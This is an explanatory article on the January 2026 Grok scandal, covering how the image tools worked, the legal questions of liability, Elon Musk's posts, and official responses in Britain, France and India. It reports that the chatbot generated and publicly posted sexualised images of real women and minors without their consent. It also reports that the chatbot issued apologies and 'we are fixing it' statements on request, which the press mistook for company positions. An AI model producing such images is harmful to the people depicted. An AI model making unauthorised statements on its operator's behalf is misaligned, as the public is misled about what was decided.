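# Elon Musk's public statements during the Grok sexual image scandal of 2026

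## Grok's image tools and the law before January 2026

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used the chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people, most of them women and some of them minors, into sexualised images. Grok's account posted many of the results in public replies. Elon Musk controls X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. During the first two weeks of January he joked about the images, warned users who made illegal ones, alleged censorship, and said on 14 January that he knew of no naked underage images generated by Grok. By 6 January, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) had reported a backlash from governments around the world. Investigations and lawsuits followed in Europe, Asia and the Americas.

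Nobody has an exact count of the images, though some estimates run into the millions. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation under the country's privacy law for businesses, takes no position on the volume but concludes that both nonconsensual intimate images and sexual images of children were present on the companies' platforms. The companies had not denied this.

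### Who controls X and Grok

Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. He founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released Grok that November. On 28 March 2025, xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network, became subsidiaries of a new holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp. Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the holding company's parent on 2 February 2026, a few weeks after the events at issue.

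The mergers changed the corporate structure more than they changed who controlled the companies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale that June, describes both deals as transactions between entities under common control. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, and the prospectus put his share of the votes after the sale at about 82.4%. xAI, as the company was called during the scandal, became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

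X Corp. and xAI have remained legally separate companies throughout. X Corp. runs the network on which the images spread, and xAI built the tool that made them.

### The routes to an image

Users could reach Grok's image tools in several ways. They could tag @Grok, an account that xAI runs, in a thread on X, and it would reply there with an image. They could also use the Grok chat inside X, which X Corp. provides to anyone with an X account, or xAI's separate Grok app and website. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. Clicking it took users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then download the result or post it on X.

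| Route | Who runs it | Who sees the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Reply from the @Grok account | xAI | Everyone who can see the thread |
| "Edit Image" button on a post | The button sits on X; xAI's website does the editing | The user, until he or she shares or posts it |
| Grok chat inside X | X Corp. | The user, and anyone to whom the user gives the link |
| Grok app and website | xAI | The user, and anyone to whom the user gives the link |

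Since July 2025, all of these routes have used one image model, Grok Imagine. A filter or paywall on the @Grok account does not affect requests typed into the website unless xAI applies it there too. Anyone checking a claim that Grok no longer makes a certain kind of image therefore has to test each route separately.

The @Grok account also differs from the other routes because it publishes the pictures it makes. A picture made in the app stays with the user who asked for it unless that user shares it, but a picture @Grok makes in a public thread is public from the start, and the account that posts it belongs to xAI. According to DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, researchers had long expected image abuse to stay hidden, with people making images on freely downloadable models and trading them in encrypted chats. On X, a harasser could have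 the picture made under the target's post, where each reply sent her a notification and anyone who saw it could share it with one click.

xAI saw less of a difference. It told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that @Grok was in many ways like any other user account, and that the account needed no privacy assessment of its own because it gave only "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The regulator disagreed, since a picture that everyone in a thread can see affects privacy differently from one on a single user's screen. It also noted that the complaints concerned mainly images made through @Grok on X.

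### From text prompts to other people's photographs

Grok could not make images until August 2024, when xAI gave paying X users a generator built on Flux, a model from the start-up Black Forest Labs. Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* (2024) described misleading, violent and copyright-infringing pictures going viral. The generator had some safeguards around nudity, but The Guardian still obtained pictures of prominent women in lingerie, including Kamala Harris, then the US vice president. Alejandra Caraballo, an instructor at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, called the release one of the most reckless she had seen. Musk responded at the time, "Grok is the most fun AI in the world!"

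That first generator worked from text. Such a model can draw a recognisable person only if it learned the face in training, so the risk is mostly limited to celebrities. An editing model starts from a photograph the user supplies, so anyone with a picture online is a possible target. In December 2024, xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) introduced Aurora, an in-house model that excelled at photorealistic images and could edit pictures that users provided, and said X users would soon be able to use the editing function. The @Grok account began generating images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. Users could then reply to a stranger's photograph and have Grok publicly post an altered version.

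The first press report of undressing requests came within weeks, when the technology site 404 Media published *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025) on 6 May. Newcombe, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, credits the discovery to Kolin Koltai of the investigative outlet Bellingcat and adds that the practice seems to have first become popular in Kenya. Grok rejected requests for full nudity but produced versions of the photographs with the women in underwear or swimwear, usually in the thread and occasionally behind a link to a separate chat. Dozens of users appeared to be asking for these images.

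When the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked Grok to explain this, it replied that the incident "highlights a gap in our safeguards" and that a review of policies was under way. Because the chatbot generated this reply, it is poor evidence of what xAI had decided. X had not responded to 404 Media by the time of publication. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* says that Grok began refusing such requests after the report appeared, which suggests that xAI could block them once it had a reason to.

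In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which better preserved a person's face from the original photograph. In August it added video generation with a "spicy" setting. An xAI employee wrote in a since-deleted post that this setting "can do nudity" (PetaPixel, *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos*, 2025). At the time, xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic likenesses of people.

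A test by The Verge showed that the setting conflicted with the policy. Its reporter Jess Weatherbed asked for an ordinary picture of the singer Taylor Swift, chose "spicy" to animate it, and received an explicit video without asking for nudity. Grok asked for Weatherbed's date of birth but did not otherwise check her age. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who helped draft British legislation on sexual deepfakes, told BBC News (*Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*) that platforms like X could have prevented this and had made "a deliberate choice not to". The BBC could not independently verify the videos. Another outlet got similar results for some famous women and blurred or blocked results for others, so the tool had some filtering, but it was inconsistent.

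The "spicy" setting made sexual content a product feature, though the later scandal largely involved @Grok and still pictures. A company that bans all sexual content can block it wholesale, but one that sells it needs filters that can distinguish real adults from invented ones, and adults from children. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX later warned investors in a 2026 filing that the mode could lead to "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

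Use of the tools to undress people in images surged in the days after the "Edit Image" button arrived. X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "adversarial users" had begun to circumvent the safeguards, and that the companies became aware of the problem on 28 December. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. Some users may have worked around filters, but the misuse itself was probably not new to the companies, since the press had reported in May 2025 that plain requests worked.

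### Who answers for an image

The law distinguishes between kinds of sexual image that press coverage often conflated. A nonconsensual intimate image is a nude or sexual image of a real person, photographed or generated, that is made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means sexual images of minors that the law forbids. The definition of CSAM varies by country and often does not require nudity, which matters for Musk's statement of 14 January. Counts of Grok's output mostly use the broader category of sexualised images, which includes people in underwear or swimwear and covers much lawful material.

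Companies also have to identify the two illegal kinds in different ways. DiResta and Szóka point out that a platform can usually recognise CSAM by matching it against a database of known images or by looking at it. An image of an adult doesn't show whether the person consented, so companies depend on reports from the people shown.

A user types the request and a company's model produces the image, so either the user or the company could be considered its maker. X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". The Commissioner replied that the companies had developed the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially, and were accountable for its output.

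Much of the criminal law is aimed at users. In Britain it was already an offence in 2025 to generate a pornographic deepfake of a child, or one used as revenge porn. Parliament had passed a wider ban on creating or requesting such images of any adult without consent, but it was not yet in force when the scandal broke. American law on generated images of children depends on whether a real child is involved. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated material that depicted no real child, though such images remain illegal if they are obscene. Several federal appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images made by altering photographs of real children, because those children are harmed. Grok's edits of real children's photographs are likewise unprotected if the results are sexual enough.

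In the United States, xAI's legal exposure depends partly on Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The law does not cover federal crimes or content that the company itself helps to develop, even "in part". DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Szóka, the president of the technology-policy think tank TechFreedom, think Grok's images fall outside Section 230 because xAI helped to develop them. Their argument is strong on its face, since xAI's model drew every altered part of the images, while a website that hosts a photograph contributes nothing to what it shows.

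A user who uploads a picture publishes it, and the platform hosts it. But when a user asks @Grok for a picture, xAI's account posts it in a reply. Musk treated the two cases as the same in early January, when he warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

The main federal statute is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish a nonconsensual intimate image, including an AI-generated one, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. Its drafters had in mind people who post pictures of former partners. DiResta and Szóka think a platform could conceivably be charged, but that the case would be difficult because a prosecutor would have to prove actual knowledge, and an automated account posts its pictures before any employee has seen them.

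European law goes furthest in requiring platforms to prevent illegal content. Britain's Online Safety Act, which the media regulator Ofcom enforces, makes platforms assess and reduce the risk of such content. The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess and reduce their services' systemic risks. Under both laws, a regulator can ask what a company did before launching a feature, regardless of who typed the requests afterwards. Regulators opened investigations of X under both laws in 2026. Ofcom had told BBC News in August 2025 that the British act covers services with AI tools that can generate pornographic material, so X and xAI had public notice of its view months before the scandal.

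The United States has no general duty of this kind. But X's own rules ban nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM, including computer-generated ones, and DiResta and Szóka suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, could treat a failure to enforce those rules as deceiving users. Once an image is reported, the Take It Down Act requires a platform to remove it and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, but it does not require Grok to refuse to make another from the same photograph. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the reporting process, so an American woman who found such a picture of herself on X in January could not yet use it.

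## 1 to 4 January 2026: Musk jokes about the images, then warns users

Musk's first posts about the trend were jokes. On 31 December 2025, when users were already asking Grok to undress women in photographs, he had it edit a picture of the actor Ben Affleck to show Musk in a bikini instead, according to Ynet's *'Grok can put a bikini on anything'*. He posted the result with the word "Perfect". *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the post to 31 December, while Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* gives 1 January, probably because the site is Japanese and it was already 1 January in Japan.

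He also shared a Grok picture of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's body in a bikini and commented "Kind hot ngl" (ngl means "not gonna lie"), according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*.

On Friday 2 January, Musk shared a viral Grok picture of a toaster in a striped bikini and wrote, "Not sure why, but I couldn't stop laughing about this one". The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported that the post received more than 8 million views within 24 hours. Ynet gives the caption as "Grok can put a bikini on anything", which may have been the text of the post Musk shared.

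The same day he replied with laugh-cry emojis to edits that put famous people, including himself, in bikinis. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reports that when one user said their feed looked like a bar packed with bikini-clad women, Musk replied with another laugh-cry emoji. Of his posts that week, this reply comes closest to showing that he had noticed how many such pictures there were, but it doesn't show that he knew the women had not agreed to them. According to the media-verification firm Copyleaks, which Ynet cites, the trend began when adult performers asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising, and other users then made similar requests about women who had not agreed.

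The objection to Musk's jokes is that he was promoting an image tool to a very large audience while other people were using it on strangers. His own pictures of a toaster and of himself in a bikini harmed nobody. Conger and colleagues found that the @Grok account posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before his posts of 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Other factors may also have contributed to the increase. xAI had added the "Edit Image" button a week before his posts, and *Live Coverage*, Dupré's (2026) running timeline for the technology site Futurism, dates the surge in undressing requests to 28 to 31 December. Musk probably made an existing trend bigger, but the figures can't show by how much.

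It is also unclear what Musk knew about the images of children. The companies say they had known of the misuse since 28 December, before he started joking, but that does not prove that anyone had told him. Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children* says he may have missed the reports, but finds this hard to reconcile with how closely he was following Grok's pictures.

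### "Legacy Media Lies" and the chatbot's apology

When reporters asked xAI for comment during these days, it replied "Legacy Media Lies". Reuters received this reply when it asked about sexualised images of children on X, and Gizmodo received it too. Several outlets printed the phrase as the company's answer to the allegations. Chan identifies it as an automated response. Because an automated message does not depend on the question, it is weak evidence that xAI denied anything. It does show that xAI had chosen to answer press inquiries with an insult, and that it left the message running during a scandal about children. X did not deny that the images existed.

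No company spokesperson was answering, so people asked Grok. Its best-known reply was the apology for the picture of two girls. The picture dates from 28 December, but the apology probably came around New Year's Eve, because Gizmodo places it within hours of Musk's post about the rocket. The apology was written in the first person, expressed deep regret, called the picture "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

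Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) traced Grok's apology to a user's request for a "heartfelt apology note" and pointed out that most news reports had left the request out. Another user soon asked for a defiant non-apology, and Grok produced one that dismissed the image as "just pixels" and told offended readers to log off. Other users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of a *Star Wars* character.

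A language model generates text that fits the request and the conversation so far. If someone asks for an apology, it will produce text in the form of one, including the usual promise to do better. It can do so even if nobody at xAI has looked into the incident, admitted fault or ordered a review. A company statement carries weight because someone who knows the facts and has the authority to speak has approved it, and because regulators and courts can later hold the company to it. Grok's text had no such approval, even though xAI runs the account that posted it.

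A second post, on the morning of 2 January, caused more confusion. When a user reported more images of minors, @Grok replied, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The "we" and the businesslike tone make this read like a message from staff. Reuters' *French ministers report Grok's sex-related content on the X platform to prosecutors* (2026) cited Grok for the lapses and the promised improvements, as it might cite a spokesperson. In *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, Fatimah (2026) wrote for the German broadcaster DW that Grok was "searching for solutions". The Daily Beast reported in its headline that X itself had admitted what Grok had done. Gizmodo was more careful and told its readers to treat neither post as official.

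Users saw no urgent repair after the post. On Tuesday 6 January, four days later, Grok published at least 90 pictures of women in swimwear or partly undressed in under five minutes, according to a *Wired* count cited by Techdirt. X did make some smaller changes. It disabled the media tab on Grok's profile, a gallery where the pictures had become conspicuous, and Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on 2 January that some of the offending images had come down.

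The claim in Grok's text that the safeguards had failed was correct, but the good evidence for it is the pictures themselves and what the companies later told the Canadian regulator.

### The warning of 3 January

On Saturday 3 January, an X user called DogeDesigner defended Grok against the complaints by comparing it to a pen. DogeDesigner argued that nobody blames a pen for offensive writing, because the writer chooses the words, and that Grok's pictures likewise depend on what users ask for. BestMediaInfo printed the exchange, in which Musk replied that people who made illegal content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

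Later that day he posted "We're not kidding" with a link to another post, which IBTimes UK's *'Not Kidding'* reproduces. He didn't write the pen comparison, though he replied to it without disagreeing. Some reports have since attributed it to him, including Storyboard18's.

X's official accounts repeated Musk's warning within hours. The Global Government Affairs account, which handles the platform's dealings with governments, did so first, according to the Indian news agency PTI. On Sunday 4 January X Safety quoted Musk's post and added that X acts against illegal content, including CSAM, by removing it, permanently suspending accounts and working with governments and the police "as necessary". It also changed his phrase "using" Grok to "using or prompting" it. The addition matters because a user who types a request under someone's photograph on X may never post the resulting picture, since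 @Grok posts it.

Musk wrote the warning himself and two corporate accounts repeated it. Unlike Grok's apology, it can therefore fairly count as the companies' position in the first week of January.

Musk's threat was vague. Dupré says he did not explain whether X or xAI would go after offenders or whether the women in the pictures would have to track down anonymous users on their own. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Grok Users After CSAM Images* describes people on X asking him what counted as illegal and how he would take legal action against users in foreign countries. A woman who wanted to report the person behind a picture also had to act quickly, because most of the requests that Reuters logged on 2 January had disappeared from X within 90 minutes. Reuters does not know whether the users or X deleted them.

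The warning also placed responsibility on users. Musk equated a request to Grok with an upload, which left X as a mere host. Lacsina read the post this way in the Gulf News article *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable*, and reported critics' reply that blaming users does not free a platform from its duty to design a safer system. Musk wrote nothing about his companies' own liability, and a law can punish both the user and the company for the same picture. But Lacsina's reading is the natural one, because Musk was answering someone who had just argued that the tool was blameless, and he mentioned consequences only for users.

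By using the word "illegal", Musk narrowed the problem further. Many of the pictures showed adult women in swimwear or underwear they had never worn, and in January 2026 it was doubtful in many countries whether making such a picture was a crime. Britain's wider ban, for example, was not yet in force. Musk's warning therefore might not cover a humiliating picture that a woman found of herself under her own post. He could have threatened users with the companies' own rules on intimate and pornographic images, which went further in places. xAI's rules also barred any sexualisation of children.

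Musk did not say which country's laws he meant either, and what is illegal varies by country. That week, India's government demanded that X stop hosting "vulgar" and "indecent" material, while American law protects a good deal of both. His warning could therefore cover quite different images for users in India and in the United States.

### How far Grok resembles a pen

DogeDesigner had a point, since users chose whose photographs to use and typed the requests. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters she had posted a picture of herself with her cat just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw that strangers were asking Grok to undress her. She assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested, more users joined in and asked for worse, knowing that she objected. Any responsibility the company bears does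 not excuse them. Techdirt, which is scathing about Musk throughout, argues that commentators underrated the legal risk these users were running by making their requests in public.

Unlike a pen, Grok sometimes refused its user's requests. During ten minutes on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis. It found that Grok complied fully with requests of this kind in at least 21 cases and partially in seven, for instance by stripping a woman to her underwear but not putting her in a bikini. Partial compliance is hard to explain if the user alone determines the image. xAI's system was allowing one degree of undress and blocking another. xAI could have set the limit elsewhere, and had apparently tightened it in May 2025 after the first press reports.

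A person with a pen also has to do the drawing, and very few of these users could have drawn a convincing picture of a stranger in her underwear. Programs that could make such pictures had existed for years, but Reuters notes that they were mostly confined to niche websites and Telegram channels and took some effort or money to use. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online abuse, told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools had lacked Grok's reach, ease of use and "integration into a large platform". Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the case and an appeal was pending in January, so Ahmed is not a neutral source, but his description of the product is accurate.

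The output also did not always follow the request, as The Verge found when it tested the "spicy" video setting in August 2025. DogeDesigner's post allowed for such cases, since he claimed only that the result depends "a lot" on what the user puts in.

The comparison with a pen is weakest on publication. Someone who writes something vile with a pen still has to decide to show it to others, whereas @Grok published its pictures on X automatically, according to Dupré and to Conger and colleagues. @Grok was more like an illustrator who takes commissions and hangs every finished piece in the shop window. The customer is to blame for ordering an abusive picture, but the illustrator may still be to blame for drawing and displaying it. DogeDesigner's comparison holds up better for pictures that users made in the Grok app and then posted themselves, although xAI's model still produced them.

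Unlike a pen maker, which has no practical way to prevent libel, xAI had filters it could adjust, and outsiders had told it what to expect. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had signed a letter in 2025 warning that xAI was close to unleashing a flood of nonconsensual deepfakes. He told Reuters that the signatories had called its image generator "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, gave a similar warning that August, according to Gizmodo. Dani Pinter, the chief legal officer of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, told Reuters that X should have removed abusive pictures from its training data and banned users who asked for illegal content. Musk threatened more or less the second of these measures on 3 January, but the first concerns the model, which users don't control.

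### The consequences in X's rules and terms

Musk's warning was that Grok users would face the same consequences as uploaders. X Safety's post listed these as removal of the content, permanent suspension of the account and cooperation with the authorities, and it linked to the X Rules and the platform's list of enforcement options. X can remove content and suspend accounts itself, but prosecution is up to the state, so Musk could promise only that X would help. The warning came with no figures for users suspended or reported.

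When Musk posted his warning, X had already announced new terms of service that hold users responsible for what Grok makes at their request. In a notice last updated on 17 December 2025, X (2025) told users that the terms would take effect on 15 January 2026 and that anyone who kept using the platform after that date would be agreeing to them. The terms make users responsible for any content they "provide, create, post, or otherwise utilize", including "inputs, prompts, outputs". ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, has a copy of the clause. X announced the terms before the undressing trend took off, so it cannot have written them in response to the scandal.

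Because the clause covers "outputs", it makes a user responsible for a picture that Grok generates, even if the picture isn't what the user wanted. X can rely on this against its own users, for instance when it closes an account or defends itself against a claim by someone who made such a picture. The clause is much less useful against anyone else, because a contract between X and its users does not bind a regulator, a prosecutor, or a woman in a photograph who has never had an account. If she does have one, the clause makes her responsible for what she creates or uses, which hardly describes a picture that a stranger requested. Since 9 October 2026, X has also held users responsible for "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf".

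### The first official reactions, in France and India

Two governments had acted before Musk posted his warning. On Friday 2 January, French ministers reported Grok's "sexual and sexist" content to prosecutors and called it "manifestly illegal". They used Article 40 of the code of criminal procedure, which obliges public officials to notify a prosecutor when they learn of an offence. Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced investigation into X over Grok-generated sexist and sexual content* summarises their press release. The ministers also alerted Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal material online, to have the pictures removed immediately. They asked the media regulator Arcom to check whether X had breached the Digital Services Act.

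French ministers referred the matter to prosecutors, since they cannot open criminal investigations themselves, as Digital Policy Alert's title implies they did. The Paris prosecutor's office was already investigating X, and it widened that case to include the deepfakes after lawmakers also complained. The investigation eventually came to include Musk himself. The ministers' complaint already differed from his account of the problem, because they objected that Grok had enabled people to make and spread the content and asked what X had failed to do.

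India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology wrote to X's chief compliance officer in India on the same day, according to News On AIR (2026), the public broadcaster's news service. The ministry had sent a general advisory on 29 December telling social media companies to review how they dealt with obscene and unlawful material. In the new letter, it complained that people were using Grok to make obscene pictures and videos of women, partly through fake accounts and partly by altering pictures that women had posted themselves. It ordered X to remove the material without destroying the evidence and to report within 72 hours on what it had done.

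The report was to cover the technical and organisational measures X had taken over Grok, its compliance officer's role, and its action against offending posts and accounts. The ministry also wanted a review of how Grok was built and governed. According to The Wire, the letter threatened legal consequences for the platform, "its responsible officers" and users who broke the law. Musk's warning a day later mentioned only the users. Storyboard18 notes that his post followed the Indian order. The order may well have prompted the post, though Musk didn't mention it.

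Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post if they exercise due diligence, and the ministry warned X that it could lose this protection. NDTV's *Grok Obscenity Row* reports that government sources later told PTI the protection was for intermediaries such as X, not for Grok as such. On that view, a company can't gain a host's legal protection for its chatbot's pictures by treating the people who request them as uploaders.

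The 72-hour deadline passed on Monday 5 January without public comment from either side, because the ministry had extended it to Wednesday 7 January. In its long reply, according to the same sources, X said it respected Indian law, called India a big market and set out its policies on taking down misleading posts and nonconsensual sexualised images. It did not say how much it had taken down, what it had done about the Grok pictures in particular or how it would prevent more of them. Someone on the government side said the reply was neither a whitewash nor defiant, "but certainly not adequate".

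The ministry sent a second notice. According to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*, officials complained that X had given assurances about punishing users but had not clearly explained what technical barriers would stop Grok from generating obscene content. Musk's warning did not clearly explain those barriers either.

X then admitted its mistake to the Indian government and promised to follow Indian law, according to the Indian account in The Hitavada's *X accepts mistake, removes 600 accounts; assures compliance*. The removal of the accounts is an early sign that X was carrying out part of the threat, but the figure came from government sources and does not show how many of the account holders had used Grok to undress someone.

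Malaysia's communications regulator announced on 3 January that it was investigating X users who had broken the country's law on indecent content, and that it would summon a company representative. The US Federal Trade Commission declined to comment to Reuters, and the Federal Communications Commission did not reply.

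## 5 to 13 January 2026: X limits image requests to subscribers and Musk alleges censorship

Late on Thursday 8 January in the United States (Friday 9 January in London), the @Grok account stopped making pictures for X users without a paid subscription. Those who asked received the notice "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers". X had previously offered both features free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

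By that week, Grok was producing sexualised images much faster than the websites that specialise in them. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of images from the @Grok account and found that roughly 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). The five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour.

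The restriction applied only to @Grok's public replies. NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* reported that anyone could still edit a picture on X with the edit button, and that the separate Grok app and website still made deepfakes for free. Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed The Verge's report that the button still worked.

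Subscribers could carry on as before, but a user without a subscription who wanted to harass a woman under her own post now had to make the picture privately and then post it himself. This extra step probably deterred some people. Conger and colleagues say the restriction significantly reduced the number of images, but they counted only what the @Grok account posted, so they can't tell how many people switched to the button, the app or the website.

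### The case for and against a paywall

Subscribers give X their personal and credit card details, which could make offenders easier to trace. CBS News' *U.K. says ban on Elon Musk's X platform "on the table"* suggests this might deter people who planned to make illegal images of minors. Emma Pickering of the domestic abuse charity Refuge said in The Independent's *Starmer takes on Musk and Trump over ‘insulting’ Grok changes* that the change "may marginally reduce volume and improve traceability". But she said it had not stopped the abuse and let X profit from harm.

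Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, doubted that the measure would even make users easier to trace, because people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods. He also told Nolan that the measure was reactive, since it could help identify an offender only after Grok had made the picture.

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Musk, said users had made explicit pictures of her, some of which showed her as a minor. She told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, and so paying. If she is right, the restriction didn't stop those accounts from requesting images. She also called the restriction a "money grab", though X's motive is unproven. St. Clair had sued Musk for sole custody of their child in 2025, so she isn't a neutral witness, but her point about verified accounts doesn't depend on her view of him.

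The paywall followed the same logic as Musk's warning of 3 January. It might help the police find a user afterwards, but it didn't change what xAI's model would draw for someone who paid. Neither company explained the decision to Nolan. An X representative said they were "looking into" the restrictions, and xAI sent its automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

### The British government's response

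Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. Byline Times' *Keir Starmer Says ‘All Options Are on the Table’* (2026) quotes a spokesman for Starmer, then the prime minister, who used that phrase on Wednesday 7 January but declined to commit the government to any specific action against the company.

Starmer repeated the phrase himself in a radio interview on Thursday 8 January. He called the images "disgraceful" and "disgusting", said "It's unlawful", and told X to get a grip. CBS News understood that the options included a ban on X. Some accounts date these remarks to 9 January, but Paul's *Starmer slams ‘insulting’ changes to Elon Musk's Grok chatbot* quotes the spokesman telling reporters that day, "You heard the Prime Minister yesterday".

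X introduced the paywall within about a day after Starmer's threat. Starmer's spokesman said the change proved that X "can move swiftly when it wants to do so". British pressure may well have hastened it, but X was under pressure elsewhere too. The European Commission had ordered X on Thursday to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and three Democratic senators wanted Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores.

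Downing Street called the paywall "insulting" to victims and said it turned the making of unlawful images into a "premium service". The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, responded the same day in her department's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (DSIT, 2026). She reminded xAI that the Online Safety Act includes a power to block services in Britain, promised Ofcom full support if it used that power, and said she expected an update from the regulator "in days not weeks". On Monday 12 January, in her *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* (Kendall, 2026), she accused X of "monetising abuse".

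Whether the images were unlawful, as Starmer said they were, depended partly on what people had done with them. Kendall told MPs that sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime, including one that showed a person in underwear. Starmer's description was therefore fair for many of the pictures posted in public replies. It was less clearly correct for pictures of adults that users made but did not share, because the wider ban on creating them was not yet in force. Kendall said the ban would take effect that week, although JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) dates the offence from February.

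Senior MPs also saw gaps in the platform rules. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, said it was "unclear" whether the Online Safety Act made creating such images illegal, according to a BBC report carried by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, doubted that the act let Ofcom regulate an AI tool's ability to undress people in photographs.

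### What Musk replied

Musk responded on the night of Friday 9 January, writing "They want any excuse for censorship" and pointing to claims that other AI programs also made pictures of women in bikinis. Bernama's *MUSK CLAIMS OUTCRY OVER GROK DEEPFAKES 'EXCUSE FOR CENSORSHIP'* (2026) describes those pictures as non-sexualised. Saunders's *Labour 'wants any excuse for censorship' says Elon Musk amid Ofcom probe* (2026) reported the post at 2.22 the next morning, along with Musk's jibe that Starmer had a lower approval rating than Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro.

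Overnight he reposted several messages criticising the government, including one with AI pictures of Starmer in a bikini, and wrote, "They just want to suppress free speech". Torre News' *Musk accuses UK of drive to ‘suppress free speech’* (2026), a copy of an article by the Russian state outlet RT, attributes the Starmer pictures to Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. RT is a weak source, but the detail would fit Musk's earlier argument about other programs. The Asia Business Daily's *Musk Calls UK Government "Fascist" in Backlash Against AI 'Grok' Crackdown* also reports that he argued the problem was old and only the tool was new.

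Musk wrote his best-known post, "Why is the UK government so fascist?", in response to a chart that ranked Britain first for arrests over online posts, according to LBC's *Musk hits out at ‘fascist’ UK as row over X*. Taken literally, the post was about the policing of speech in general and did not mention Grok. Musk had been attacking Starmer for 18 months and had already called him "tyrannical". But he wrote the post while ministers were threatening to support a block on X, and most readers would have connected the two.

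The complaints about Grok concerned sexualised pictures of real people who had not agreed to them, and of children. Musk's comparison with other AI programs would be fair grounds to suspect selective enforcement if ministers tolerated the same pictures from Google or OpenAI. But a program that can draw a woman in a bikini does not necessarily produce such pictures on a similar scale or post them under the victim's own photograph. The regulator had not singled out X either. Ofcom (2026) had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms in less than a year and had fined an AI nudification site for lacking robust age checks.

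DiResta and Szóka make a different comparison with Google. When Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, Musk condemned its "insane" output, and Google disabled the model's image generation until it fixed the problem. xAI kept Grok's image tools running and charged for one way of using them.

### Support from American officials

Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, made the free speech argument a day before Musk did. On Thursday 8 January she wrote on X that if Starmer succeeded in banning the platform, she would move forward with legislation to sanction "not only Starmer, but Britain as a whole", and Musk shared her threat. According to Quinn's *US congresswoman threatens to 'sanction Britain' if Starmer bans X over deepfakes*, she also cited the tariffs, visa revocations and sanctions that followed Brazil's dispute with X as a precedent, blamed Grok's output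 on the "technical bugs" of a new technology, and called the affair "a political war against Elon Musk and free speech".

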